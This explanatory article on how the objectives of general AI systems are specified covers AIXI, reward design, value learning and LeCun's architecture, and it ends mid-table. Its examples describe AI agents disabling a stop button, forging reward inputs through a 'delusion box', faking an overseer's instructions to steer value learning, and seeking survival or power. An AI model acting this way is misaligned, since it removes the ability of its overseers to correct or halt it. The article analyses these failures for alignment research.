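# Where the Objective of a Generally Intelligent System Would Come From, and Why the Question Is Often Deferred

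## What an objective does in an intelligent system

In artificial intelligence, an objective is whatever in a system ranks outcomes as better or worse. A chess program's objective ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. Engineers use several terms for objectives. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a system a score for what happens, which training or planning is designed to raise. A *cost function* is the same thing with the sign reversed, so a lower score is better. A *goal* specifies a state to reach. Philosophers sometimes speak of a machine's "values", and *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) uses that word to mean only the objective function.

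Where an objective comes from matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn and carry out roughly the range of tasks that people can. Most of the many published AGI designs describe at length how the system would learn, predict and plan, but they often describe its objective only briefly. Some leave the objective until the rest of the system works, occasionally for good reasons.

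### The parts of an agent

A robot that carries glassware around a laboratory building is an *agent*, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its *world model* predicts what will happen, including the results of the robot's own actions. For example, it might predict that taking the east corridor at full speed will get the robot to its destination in four minutes but break two flasks. Its *planner* proposes courses of action and uses the world model to predict the outcome of each. The reward or cost function scores those outcomes. The *value function*, or critic, is a learned estimate of the reward or cost still to come, which lets the planner judge a plan without simulating it to the end. A *policy* is a rule, usually learned, that goes straight from a situation to an action. Some agents have only a policy, and others use one to help select which plans to examine.

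The standard mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods by which an agent learns through trial and error to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The value V(s) is that expected sum for an agent starting from state s.

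*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, points out that the environment determines the states, actions and transitions, while the task designer has to craft the reward, often from only a description of what people want. The reward is also harder to correct. If the world model predicts that a trip will take four minutes and it takes six, the robot can use that data to correct the model. Observations don't correct a reward function in this way, because it can be wrong only by failing to match what its author intended. The exception is designs that treat the author's opinion as an observation.

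Reward and value are easy to confuse. A reward function defines what a system is meant to achieve, while a value function is a learned estimate of how much reward is likely to follow from a given state. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, uses chess as an example. The reward is 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one, and 0 for every other. The system gets no reward for keeping its queen, but a good value function will still assign a high value to positions where the queen is safe, because they tend to lead to wins.

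MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns to estimate its reward. DeepMind (2020) explained that it does this by trying to predict the reward it last observed, which comes from the game. The agent therefore learns an estimate of an objective that still has to come from outside the agent.

### Why prediction does not supply a preference

The reward function can be a very small part of a program. *We need a field of reward function design* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) uses the example of AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero gets better and better at winning when it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but if the two signs are swapped, it gets better and better at losing. The result in Reversi would be a superhuman player of a different game, in which both sides try to lose.

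Byrnes elsewhere gives an even simpler example, in which MuZero's reward is fixed at zero. Every plan then has the same score, so nothing in the search favours one move over another, and play stays arbitrary however long training lasts. No aim, benevolent or otherwise, emerges during training. MuZero is perhaps a slightly unfair test, because its model learns to predict only rewards, values and the outcome of its own search, so a reward of zero leaves it very little to learn. An agent whose world model trained on raw camera images would be a clearer example, because its predictions could keep improving indefinitely and still give it no reason to choose one action over another.

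Philosophers call the underlying point the *is/ought gap* and usually trace it to David Hume: no set of statements about how things are implies, by itself, a statement about how they ought to be. Byrnes gives an everyday example in *Valence & Normativity*, in which a person lying in bed thinks of getting up. His world model can represent getting up and staying in bed equally well, so something else has to determine which he does.

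In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that a machine would not pick up good aims just by being clever and watching people. Someone who watches a man standing in a queue can learn what the man wants, and that people who stand there get ice cream after a few minutes. These facts lead the onlooker to join the queue only if the onlooker already likes ice cream. Similarly, a machine could know human values in great detail but only as facts about humans, much as a hunter knows what a deer wants. The argument is about agents that choose their actions by reward and planning. Byrnes makes an exception for language models, because pretraining turns the human text they observe directly into a tendency to produce text like it.

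Some moral philosophers reject Hume's gap and hold that a good enough reasoner would discover moral facts. But discovering them might not make it act ethically. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes leaves open whether moral facts exist and argues that an agent with no drive to act ethically would have no reason to act on them, except as a means to something else. His evidence is that some highly capable people can answer questions about justice correctly and remain unmoved by it. This evidence is about humans, and partly about his own acquaintances, so it shows that competence can exist without conscience, but not how often it would in a machine.

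The general claim, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the *orthogonality thesis*, is that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. AlphaZero with its signs swapped is a small example. The thesis is weaker than people sometimes think, because it doesn't specify which goals developers will actually produce. The word "almost" is also needed, because some aims may be necessary for competence. Byrnes thinks that an AGI would need something like a curiosity drive early in its training to learn enough to be intelligent. But curiosity doesn't determine what the learning is for, and Byrnes notes that programmers can put whatever they like into that part of the reward function, including the balance of a bank account.

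### One robot and two cost functions

Suppose the laboratory robot's world model is perfect and its planner has found three plans. The rushed plan takes 4 minutes and breaks two flasks. The careful plan takes 7 minutes and breaks nothing. In the no-stop plan, the robot first disables its own stop button, which staff sometimes press to let a trolley past, and so makes the trip in 3 minutes without breaking anything. Cost A is the number of minutes taken. Cost B is the number of minutes plus 10 for each breakage.

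| Plan | Minutes | Breakages | Stop button | Cost A | Cost B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 4 | 2 | works | 4 | 24 |
| Careful | 7 | 0 | works | 7 | 7 |
| No-stop | 3 | 0 | disabled | **3** | **3** |

If the no-stop plan is left out, the robot rushes under cost A and takes care under cost B. An engineer would switch from A to B after the first flask broke, and the switch would work.

When the no-stop plan is on the list, the robot selects it under either cost function. Neither function includes the button, so the button has zero weight. The world model may represent the button accurately and even predict that the staff will be angry, but that prediction doesn't affect the score. The robot doesn't need to be hostile or attached to its own survival to select this plan, because the plan's cost is three rather than seven.

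The engineer could add a penalty of 100 for disabling the button. The no-stop plan would then have a cost of 103, and the planner would choose the careful plan again. But if the planner found a plan that left the button alone and locked the staff out of the corridor, that plan would still have a cost of 3. Each correction covers only what its author thought of. A better planner can therefore make the outcome worse even with the same cost function, because it searches further and finds plans that nobody thought to penalize.

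### How objectives go wrong

The no-stop plan is a case of *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the written objective in a way its author did not want. It is also called reward hacking or outer misalignment. The best-known documented case is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game Coast Runners. As Byrnes recounts in the *Era of Experience* essay, the programmers wanted the agent to follow the course, but it piled up points by spinning in circles while on fire. The programmers could easily have fixed this by rewarding waypoints along the route or deleting the objects that gave the points.

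Experts write scores that an agent can maximize without doing the task, as the burning boat did, mostly because the true measure of success is hard to learn from. That measure is often 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, and an agent that starts out incompetent may never receive the 1. Experts therefore replace it with a score that gives points along the way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes how they typically choose this score through an ad hoc search for whatever makes training go well.

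Confusing reward with value does its damage at the intermediate steps toward a goal. Van Roy describes a toy world in which an agent earns nothing in a waiting room, loses 1 point per turn on a stepping stone, and then reaches a prize before returning to the waiting room. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 20 points and that leaving the waiting room takes 100 turns on average. The agent does best by repeating this cycle, which earns 19 points every 102 turns on average, or about 0.19 per turn.

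Now suppose the designer marks the stepping stone +1 instead of its true −1 because it leads to the prize. Going round now appears to earn 21 points per 102 turns, or about 0.21 per turn, while sitting on the stepping stone appears to earn 1 per turn. So the agent sits there and, by the true measure, loses a point every turn, which is the worst possible result in this toy world. Van Roy states a more general theorem. However slightly the designer blends value into reward, the agent will get the worst result in some versions of this world with a big enough prize and a long enough wait.

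Something like this happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers trained an agent on people's choices between short stretches of play, and the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy argues that people choose partly by where a stretch of play is heading, and that the training method treated this as a preference for ladders.

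Even when the written objective is right, an agent can learn an aim that matches it in training but departs from it in new situations. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, or inner misalignment. Lauro Langosco and colleagues documented a case in 2022 using CoinRun, a simple platform game. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, and the agent learned to get there. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping over obstacles as skillfully as before. The reward had always been for getting the coin, but during training, going right always led to it.

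In an agent that plans, the value function is where to look for this failure, because it judges a plan before the agent carries it out. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug. On his account of the brain, the innate reward for taking it would be high, but their learned estimate of its value is low, and they act on the learned estimate. Some people also take medication that blunts the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is sensible for the person, but similar behavior in an AI would worry a programmer who wrote the reward function and expected it to govern. Normally the reward corrects the value function after the agent acts. If the plan was to rewrite the reward function, or to copy the agent onto a computer elsewhere, the correction comes too late.

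*Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of very different goals to favour the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The robot benefits slightly from a disabled stop button while delivering flasks, and it would also benefit while mopping floors. A reward tied to a bank balance would favour honest work if the agent were weak. Byrnes suggests that it would favour borrowing money and breaking into the bank's website if the agent were stronger. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* states the thesis more starkly, claiming roughly that an AGI would by default seek power, including power over people. It then presents an algorithm meant to be an exception.

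*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* is a serious dissent, written after thousands of hours spent proving theorems about power-seeking, time it now regards as misdirected. It argues that the error was to assume that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward, when in practice it has been one of the best tools for getting AI systems to behave. This seems right as a warning about trained policies, because a system need not pursue the reward that shaped its habits, and the CoinRun agent plainly did not. The warning applies less to the laboratory robot, which compares plans by a written cost and takes the one with the lowest. How much convergence to expect therefore depends on how a design uses its objective as well as on what the objective contains.

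### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described this problem in *Science* as early as May 1960. His paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, starts with programs that played checkers. A programmer chose the factors that mattered, such as pieces gained and mobility, and the machine adjusted their weights based on its record of won and lost games. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. In present-day terms, the machine was learning a value function, while the definition of a win stayed fixed.

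Wiener then considers cases where winning is harder to define. A machine meant to direct a nuclear war cannot learn from real ones, so it must train on a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while the country is destroyed. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concludes that if people cannot step in once a fast machine has started, they had better make sure beforehand that the aim they gave it is "the purpose which we really desire".

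An owner can get by with a mediocre objective if they can watch the machine and halt it, which is how engineers dealt with the burning boat. The no-stop plan is troubling because it removes the owner's ability to step in, and does so as a by-product of a badly written cost function.

Wiener blamed incomplete communication between the human and the machine about their common purpose. LaCroix makes a related diagnosis using the *principal-agent problem* from economics, which arises whenever one party appoints another to act for it. A customer who orders groceries online wants them fresh, but the grocer wants to get rid of whatever is about to expire, and the customer cannot see the shelf. On this account, the conflict of aims would be manageable if the customer knew everything the grocer knew. The comparison is useful but limited, because a grocer already has aims, whereas somebody has to give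 a machine its aims.

### What a design can leave out

A design for general intelligence can fully specify how the world model learns, how the planner searches and how the value function updates without specifying the reward, and therefore what the system should aim for. Byrnes reckons that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. That is reasonable for a textbook, since the reader will bring a task. But for a machine meant to act across the whole range of human affairs, specifying the reward function is the hard part. Van Roy thinks that an accurate reward function for complex domains is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write down.

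We can tell whether and how a design supplies an objective by asking three questions. The first is who or what provides it, which could be a programmer, a user, a company, evolution or the system itself. The second is what form it takes, such as a line of code, a quantity measured in the world, a network trained on people's judgments or a page of English. The third is whether it is added before the system can do much or after it already can.

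## AIXI, an ideal agent whose reward comes from outside

AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that learns to act well in an environment it initially knows nothing about. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced it in 2000. Nobody can build it, since it would need unlimited computing power, but theorists compare real systems to it as an ideal. Its definition specifies that the objective comes from outside the agent, as a number among its inputs.

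*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI as an agent that takes turns with its environment. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent treats every computer program that could turn its actions into observations and rewards as a hypothesis about the environment. It discards the programs that fail to reproduce its experience so far, gives more weight to the shorter programs that remain, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

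### The formula term by term

In cycle k, AIXI's action is

aₖ = argmaxₐ maxₚ Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

Here q is a program that simulates an environment, and the sum runs over every program that fits the history. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a form of Occam's razor, which Hutter took from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. The symbol p stands for a policy, and V(p, q) = rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward that p would collect in environment q from the current cycle, k, through the agent's last cycle, m. The agent finds the policy with the highest weighted total and takes that policy's next action.

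Suppose the laboratory robot ran on this formula and only two programs still fitted its history. (The real sum has infinitely many.) In the shorter program, the staff give a reward of 1 for every flask delivered. In the other, which is three bits longer, they give 1 only if the flask arrives intact. Both fit because the robot has not broken anything yet. It now has time for three rushed trips, each of which would break a flask, or two careful ones. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so rushing scores 8 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 24, taking care scores 8 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 18, and the robot rushes. When the first broken flask earns nothing, the shorter program no longer fits, and the robot slows down.

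AIXI has known weaknesses as a theory of learning. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to length l and running time t, and still needs computing time on the order of t·2^l. In his "heaven and hell" example, the agent's first action determines whether every later reward is 1 or 0, and no agent can know beforehand which action to take. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that badly chosen starting weights can keep AIXI from ever converging on optimal behavior, though extra exploration helps. Faster computers and better exploration would ease some of these problems but would not change where the reward comes from.

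### Reward as an input

Hutter starts by observing that, except in special cases, we know neither the environment nor the utility function in advance. (A *utility function* is another form of objective, which assigns a number to a whole course of events.) He presents AIXI as a solution to both problems. The agent works out the environment for itself but receives the utility function piece by piece, as rewards.

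*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a recent restatement of the theory, describes AIXI as treating all computable reward functions as hypotheses about the world. The question of what people want thus becomes one of predicting what will increase the reward. AIXI can become extremely good at this, but only because something is already sending it a reward. Hutter intended people to do so. He wrote that humans would eventually be the agent's environment and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". In his account, people supply the objective as one number per cycle throughout the agent's life, but the formula would work the same way if the reward came from a thermometer or a faulty wire.

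This leaves the sender with a lot to do. The job is easy in a series of chess games, because a reward of 1 after each win is enough for AIXI to work out the value of a queen for itself. But to reward AIXI for running a hospital, the sender would have to be able to tell, in every cycle, how well the hospital was being run.

### The same device in a measure of intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter built a definition of intelligence on the same arrangement. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define it informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Testing this ability requires a way to give the agent a goal. Building one in would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining one in words would assume too much of the agent, since explaining does not work well even with a dog. They therefore add a reward signal, and note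 that they "have not said anything about what causes different levels of reward". They consider this omission a strength because it lets the framework cover any goal.

The formal measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where μ is an environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale that never exceeds 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction.

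In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads. A right guess wins a dollar, so with fair coins the best strategy is always to guess one. If the game paid for wrong guesses instead, the coins would behave the same way, but it would be a different environment under this definition, because the environment includes the goal. The second game's program is barely longer, so it has almost as much weight in the sum, and an agent with a top score would be good at both games. Υ therefore measures how well an agent would pursue whatever goal it received, and so assumes the orthogonality thesis.

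The weights do favor some goals over others, because rewards with shorter programs count exponentially more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection seems stronger for goals than for physics, since the laws of nature may well be short, but there is less reason to expect a full statement of what people want to be.

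### An agent that can falsify its inputs

A third program would also fit the laboratory robot's history, and it is the true one: a reward of 1 arrives whenever the reward wire carries a 1, whatever put it there. The short entry *Delusion Box* recounts an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

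In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would do this. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, so that everything the agent observes passes through it. The box initially passes observations on unchanged, but the agent may reprogram it with each action. They considered four agents, all modeled on AIXI and differing mainly in their utility functions.

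The *reinforcement-learning agent* gets its utility from the reward in its input, and it can set the box to show a reward of 1 forever. If P is the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r is the average reward it would get without using it, the agent will use the box at the latest when P exceeds 1/(2 − r). That threshold is about 67% when r is 0.5 and 91% when r is 0.9, so a higher r can delay the agent's use of the box but does not prevent it.

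The *goal-seeking agent* has a goal written into its code instead of a reward signal. It gets a utility of 1 the first time its observations show that the goal has been reached, halved for each step of delay. This agent also uses the box, because it can forge the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If forging takes 3 steps and the real work takes 10, forging is the better choice as long as it has more than a 2⁻⁷ (about 0.8%) chance of working. Moving the objective from the environment into the agent therefore does not help if the agent still judges success by its observations.

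The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it makes the box produce monotonous observations. The exception is the *knowledge-seeking agent*, whose utility comes from ruling out hypotheses about the world. Because it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself, Ring and Orseau conclude that it would not use the box consistently.

They also supposed that the environment could rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then has unlimited reward for as long as its code stays intact. In the simple case they analyzed, it does best by behaving exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. This is an extreme form of instrumental convergence, because survival is normally a means to completing a task, and here the agent no longer pursues the task at all.

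Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" backed by "arguments", and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to learn about the delusion box. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for AGI. Such an agent would keep paying attention to the real world, but somebody would still have to give it a reason to care about anything there except as a source of information. Without one, it would have no reason to avoid harming what it studies.

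In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed a different remedy, in which the agent first infers a model of its environment from its inputs and then computes utility from the model's state. Such a robot would predict that forging its inputs leaves the flasks broken, so it would gain nothing by forging them. Hibbard acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that this requires an accurate model, but adds that agents with inaccurate models have simpler ways to fail. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. A harder problem is that the designer must describe a flask before the agent has learned its model, without knowing how the model will represent one. Hibbard proposes writing the utility function as specifications that the agent later matches to structures in its learned model.

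### Learning which utility function is right

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, dropped the reward signal and gave the agent a pool of candidate utility functions, each with a probability that changes with the evidence. The agent chooses

aₖ = argmaxₐ Σ_h P(h | past, a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

where h is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and U is one of the candidates. For each possible future, the agent averages the scores that the candidates give it, using the probabilities they would have *if that future came about*. *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can bring someone a sandwich at home or at work.

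Suppose the laboratory robot has two candidate objectives, Speed with probability 0.6 and Care with probability 0.4. It can also ask the manager which is right, but it loses 1 point for asking.

| Plan | Score under Speed | Score under Care | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Take care | 6 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Ask, then do what the answer favors | 9 | 7 | **8.2** |

Speed is more likely to be the right objective, but if the robot cannot ask, it works carefully, because rushing would be so bad if the objective were Care. If it can ask, it does, without having been programmed to consult people. An agent certain of its objective would never give anything up to get the answer.

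The example assumes that the manager's word is evidence. Suppose the rule for P(U | h) is "if the robot hears the manager's voice telling it to hurry, Speed is right". The robot could then play a recording of the manager, which also takes 1 off the score, and rush. In that future Speed has probability 1 and the plan scores 9, which beats 8.2. A better rule would not count a recording the robot played itself as evidence. The probabilities would then stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and playing the recording would score at most 5.8. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when agents that learn their values have this kind of incentive to steer the learning, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

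So Dewey's agent still needs someone to supply the pool and the rule of evidence. That person could fill the pool the way AIXI fills its list of environments, with every computable utility function, weighted by simplicity, but would still need the rule to narrow it down. A wrong prediction is enough to eliminate an environment program, but no observation can eliminate a utility function until someone has decided what counts as evidence about utility. That decision is a large part of value specification. Assistance games, in which the machine treats a person's behavior as evidence of what the person wants, are one attempt to make that decision.

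### AIXI with a utility function in place of reward

In December 2025, Hutter himself co-authored a proposal to remove the reward from AIXI. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function u over histories, and the agent maximizes the expected value of u. The environment then needs to send only observations. One of the paper's motives is that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose.

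They show that this works if u is *continuous*, which roughly means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility as precisely as one likes. Without that condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. The agent should press at some point, but waiting one more step is always better. Some objectives that are easy to write down are therefore impossible to maximize.

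The theory of AIXI also has to assign a value to the agent's death. Some of the programs on AIXI's list stop producing output, and the usual reading is that the agent has died and earns 0 from then on. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one has an even chance each time of giving 2 or killing the agent. If the rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. But if all the rewards are negative, death is the best result available, as it would be for a robot that gets a negative reward for every minute it runs and 0 once it is destroyed. Subtracting the same amount from every reward would make no difference to an agent that could not die, but it can lead one that can die to prefer death.

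Wyeth and Hutter offer another reading, in which the agent does not know what comes next when a program stops predicting, and plans for the worst continuation. They concede that ignorance does not require this pessimism. On either reading, the user must supply u. They want a "modular and user-specifiable utility function", and the mathematics now accommodates one, but they do not propose a particular function.

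### Whether one number can carry any goal

AIXI's reward is a single number, and so is the u that replaces it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of one numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a ranking of histories, and of gambles between histories, and find that the hypothesis is true exactly when the ranking satisfies five conditions.

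Four of these come from the classical theory of rational choice. *Completeness* means that for any two options, either one is preferred or both are equally good. *Transitivity* rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Independence* means that mixing the same third option into both A and B, at the same odds, never reverses the preference between them. *Continuity* means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Together these guarantee a utility for every complete history, but a reward based on that utility might depend on everything that has happened to the agent.

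The fifth condition makes it possible to compute the reward from the latest step alone, which researchers call a *Markov* reward. It requires that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where t is a first step, h is whatever follows, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. If two histories begin with the same step, that step may shrink the difference between their continuations but can never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal fits a Markov reward of this kind if and only if it meets all five conditions.

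Some ordinary-sounding goals cannot be expressed as a reward that depends only on the agent's current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another of the paper's examples fits the laboratory robot. Suppose the robot should go out by one corridor and come back by the other, in either order. If the reward depends only on where the robot is and which corridor it takes, going out east and back west must earn the top score, M, and so must going out west and back east. Those two round trips add up to 2M. Going east both ways and going west both ways involve the same four one-way journeys, so they also add up to 2M. They cannot both score below M, so no such reward can express the task.

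Bowling and colleagues point out that the original preference breaks their fifth condition, because the value of the return journey depends on the journey out. Adding the outbound corridor to the robot's state fixes this. The limitation is therefore in what the reward can depend on, and a single number is still enough if it can also depend on which corridor the robot took out.

Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. They found an efficient method for constructing a suitable reward or determining that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. This matters for a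 general agent because its designer cannot list the environments in advance.

*Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argues for giving agents several rewards at once. It replies to *Reward is Enough*, by David Silver, Sutton and others, which argues that maximizing a single reward is enough for general intelligence. Silver and his co-authors allow for several objectives but say that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of them. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums miss some solutions. For illustration, suppose that three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. Any weights that add up to 1 give the balanced policy a score of 4 and one of the extremes at least 5, so no weighting selects the balanced policy, even though many people would choose it.

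Limits cause a similar problem. Suppose the robot should make as many deliveries as possible while breaking no more than one flask a day on average. A fast routine makes 10 deliveries a day but breaks 2 flasks, which is over the limit, so it loses to a careful routine that makes 6 and breaks none. Now let a coin toss decide each day whether the robot works or stays idle. The fast routine then averages 5 deliveries and 1 breakage, which is within the limit, and it beats the careful routine, which averages 3 deliveries. The preference has reversed, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude that objectives with such limits do not always count as goals in their sense. One could equally conclude that the conditions are too strict, since engineers set limits like this all the time.

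Completeness can also be disputed. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley cites impossibility theorems in ethics that arise when several objectives cannot be reduced to one another, and advises against giving an AGI a utility function.

The practical case for several rewards seems stronger than the mathematical one. Vamplew and colleagues contend that separate rewards for safety, speed and cost are usually easier to write than one formula containing every trade-off, and that people can change the balance later without retraining the agent from scratch. They propose that the agent learn a set of policies, one for each way of weighing the objectives, and that an overseer review the results and adjust. The overseer can then see what the trade-offs lead to before making them, but still has to make them. They allow that the overseer could be a person, another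 AGI, or the AGI itself.

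## LeCun's architecture and its intrinsic cost module

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed an agent whose objective is a fixed component that engineers write before the agent learns anything, unlike AIXI, which receives its reward from outside in every cycle. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was then at Meta. He presented the paper as a vision rather than a technical result, and wrote that others had already formulated almost all of its ideas. He aimed to combine them into an agent that learns about the world mostly by watching it and plans its actions to keep a built-in cost low.

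### The modules

LeCun divides the agent into six modules. If the laboratory robot ran on his design, *perception* would estimate the current state of the building from camera images and other sensor readings. The *world model* would fill in what the sensors missed and predict the results of a proposed series of actions. The *cost module* would assign every state, real or predicted, a single number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort. The *actor* would propose actions and send the chosen ones to the motors, and the *short-term memory* would record states together with their costs. The *configurator* would prepare the other modules for the current task, for example by making perception attend to flasks.

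LeCun devotes about 20 of the paper's 48 pages to the world model, which he considers the main obstacle to progress in AI. He proposes building it as a *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. A model that had to predict every pixel of a video would waste capacity on details that can't be predicted precisely, such as carpet texture and leaves in the wind. A JEPA encodes its input as a list of numbers (a *representation*) and predicts only the representation of what comes next, so its encoder can omit those details. Training has to prevent the encoder from producing the same representation for every input, which would make the predictions always correct but useless. LeCun proposes stacking several JEPAs, with the lower ones predicting fine movements over the next few seconds and the higher ones predicting broad outcomes over minutes, such as the robot's arrival in the east wing.

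### One planning cycle

A cycle begins when perception estimates the current state, s[0]. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states s[1], s[2], … that would follow. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores. The actor then adjusts the actions to lower the total, and the prediction and scoring repeat until the total stops falling. Only the first action, or the first few, goes to the motors. The memory stores the states and their costs, and the cycle starts again with new sensor readings.

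Control engineers have used this procedure, called *model-predictive control*, for decades. LeCun's version differs in that the agent learns its world model and part of its cost. The modules are also *differentiable*, so the actor can calculate how a small change in any action would alter the total cost. It can then adjust its actions to lower that cost instead of trying actions at random.

LeCun calls this deliberate planning Mode-2. It is slow, and the agent can do it for only one task at a time, so he adds a faster Mode-1, in which the agent uses a policy to choose its action without using the world model or the cost. The policy learns to imitate the results of Mode-2 planning, much as a learner driver's careful decisions turn into habits.

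### The cost, term by term

The cost of a state s has a fixed part, the *intrinsic cost* (IC), and a learned part, the *trainable critic* (TC):

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + … + uₖ·ICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁·TC₁(s) + … + vₗ·TCₗ(s)

Each ICᵢ is a drive, such as avoiding collisions, and uᵢ is its weight. The critic predicts future intrinsic cost, so it is a value function with its sign reversed. To train it, the agent takes a state from memory and the intrinsic cost it recorded some time δ later, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error (IC(s at time τ+δ) − TC(s at time τ))².

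Suppose the laboratory robot has a flask to deliver and a low battery, and can plan three steps ahead. The direct route is smooth, but a detour past the charger crosses a rough floor, which would jolt the robot and raise its intrinsic cost.

| Plan | Intrinsic cost | Critic's forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 + 1 + 1 | 0 + 2 + 6 | 11 |
| Past the charger | 2 + 2 + 2 | 0 + 0 + 0 | **6** |

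The direct route has an intrinsic cost of 3 and the detour has 6, so on intrinsic cost alone the robot would take the direct route. But the critic has learned from earlier trips that a battery that is low halfway down the corridor tends to go flat, so the robot takes the detour.

In most reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward for a state only by reaching it. LeCun's agent can calculate the intrinsic cost of a state it has only imagined, because the cost function is built into the agent. It computes the cost from its model of the world, as Hibbard proposed, which gives it similar protection against forged inputs.

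LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the intrinsic cost, to prevent a drift toward bad behavior. But the configurator sets the weights on the cost's terms, so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. If it could set a weight to zero, it could switch off a drive that no other part of the agent can change. LeCun acknowledges some of this danger, warning that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control. The paper doesn't set a minimum value for each safety-related weight, though this would be easy to add.

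### The drives LeCun names

LeCun writes that the design of the intrinsic cost "determines the nature of the agent's behavior". He suggests what it might contain in two short passages, which the following table combines.

| Concern | Lowers the cost | Raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's body | A full energy supply; standing up and walking | Pain; excessive force; dangerous heat, fire, chemicals or electricity; heavy power use; low energy reserves |
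| Learning | New situations; actions with an observable effect | |
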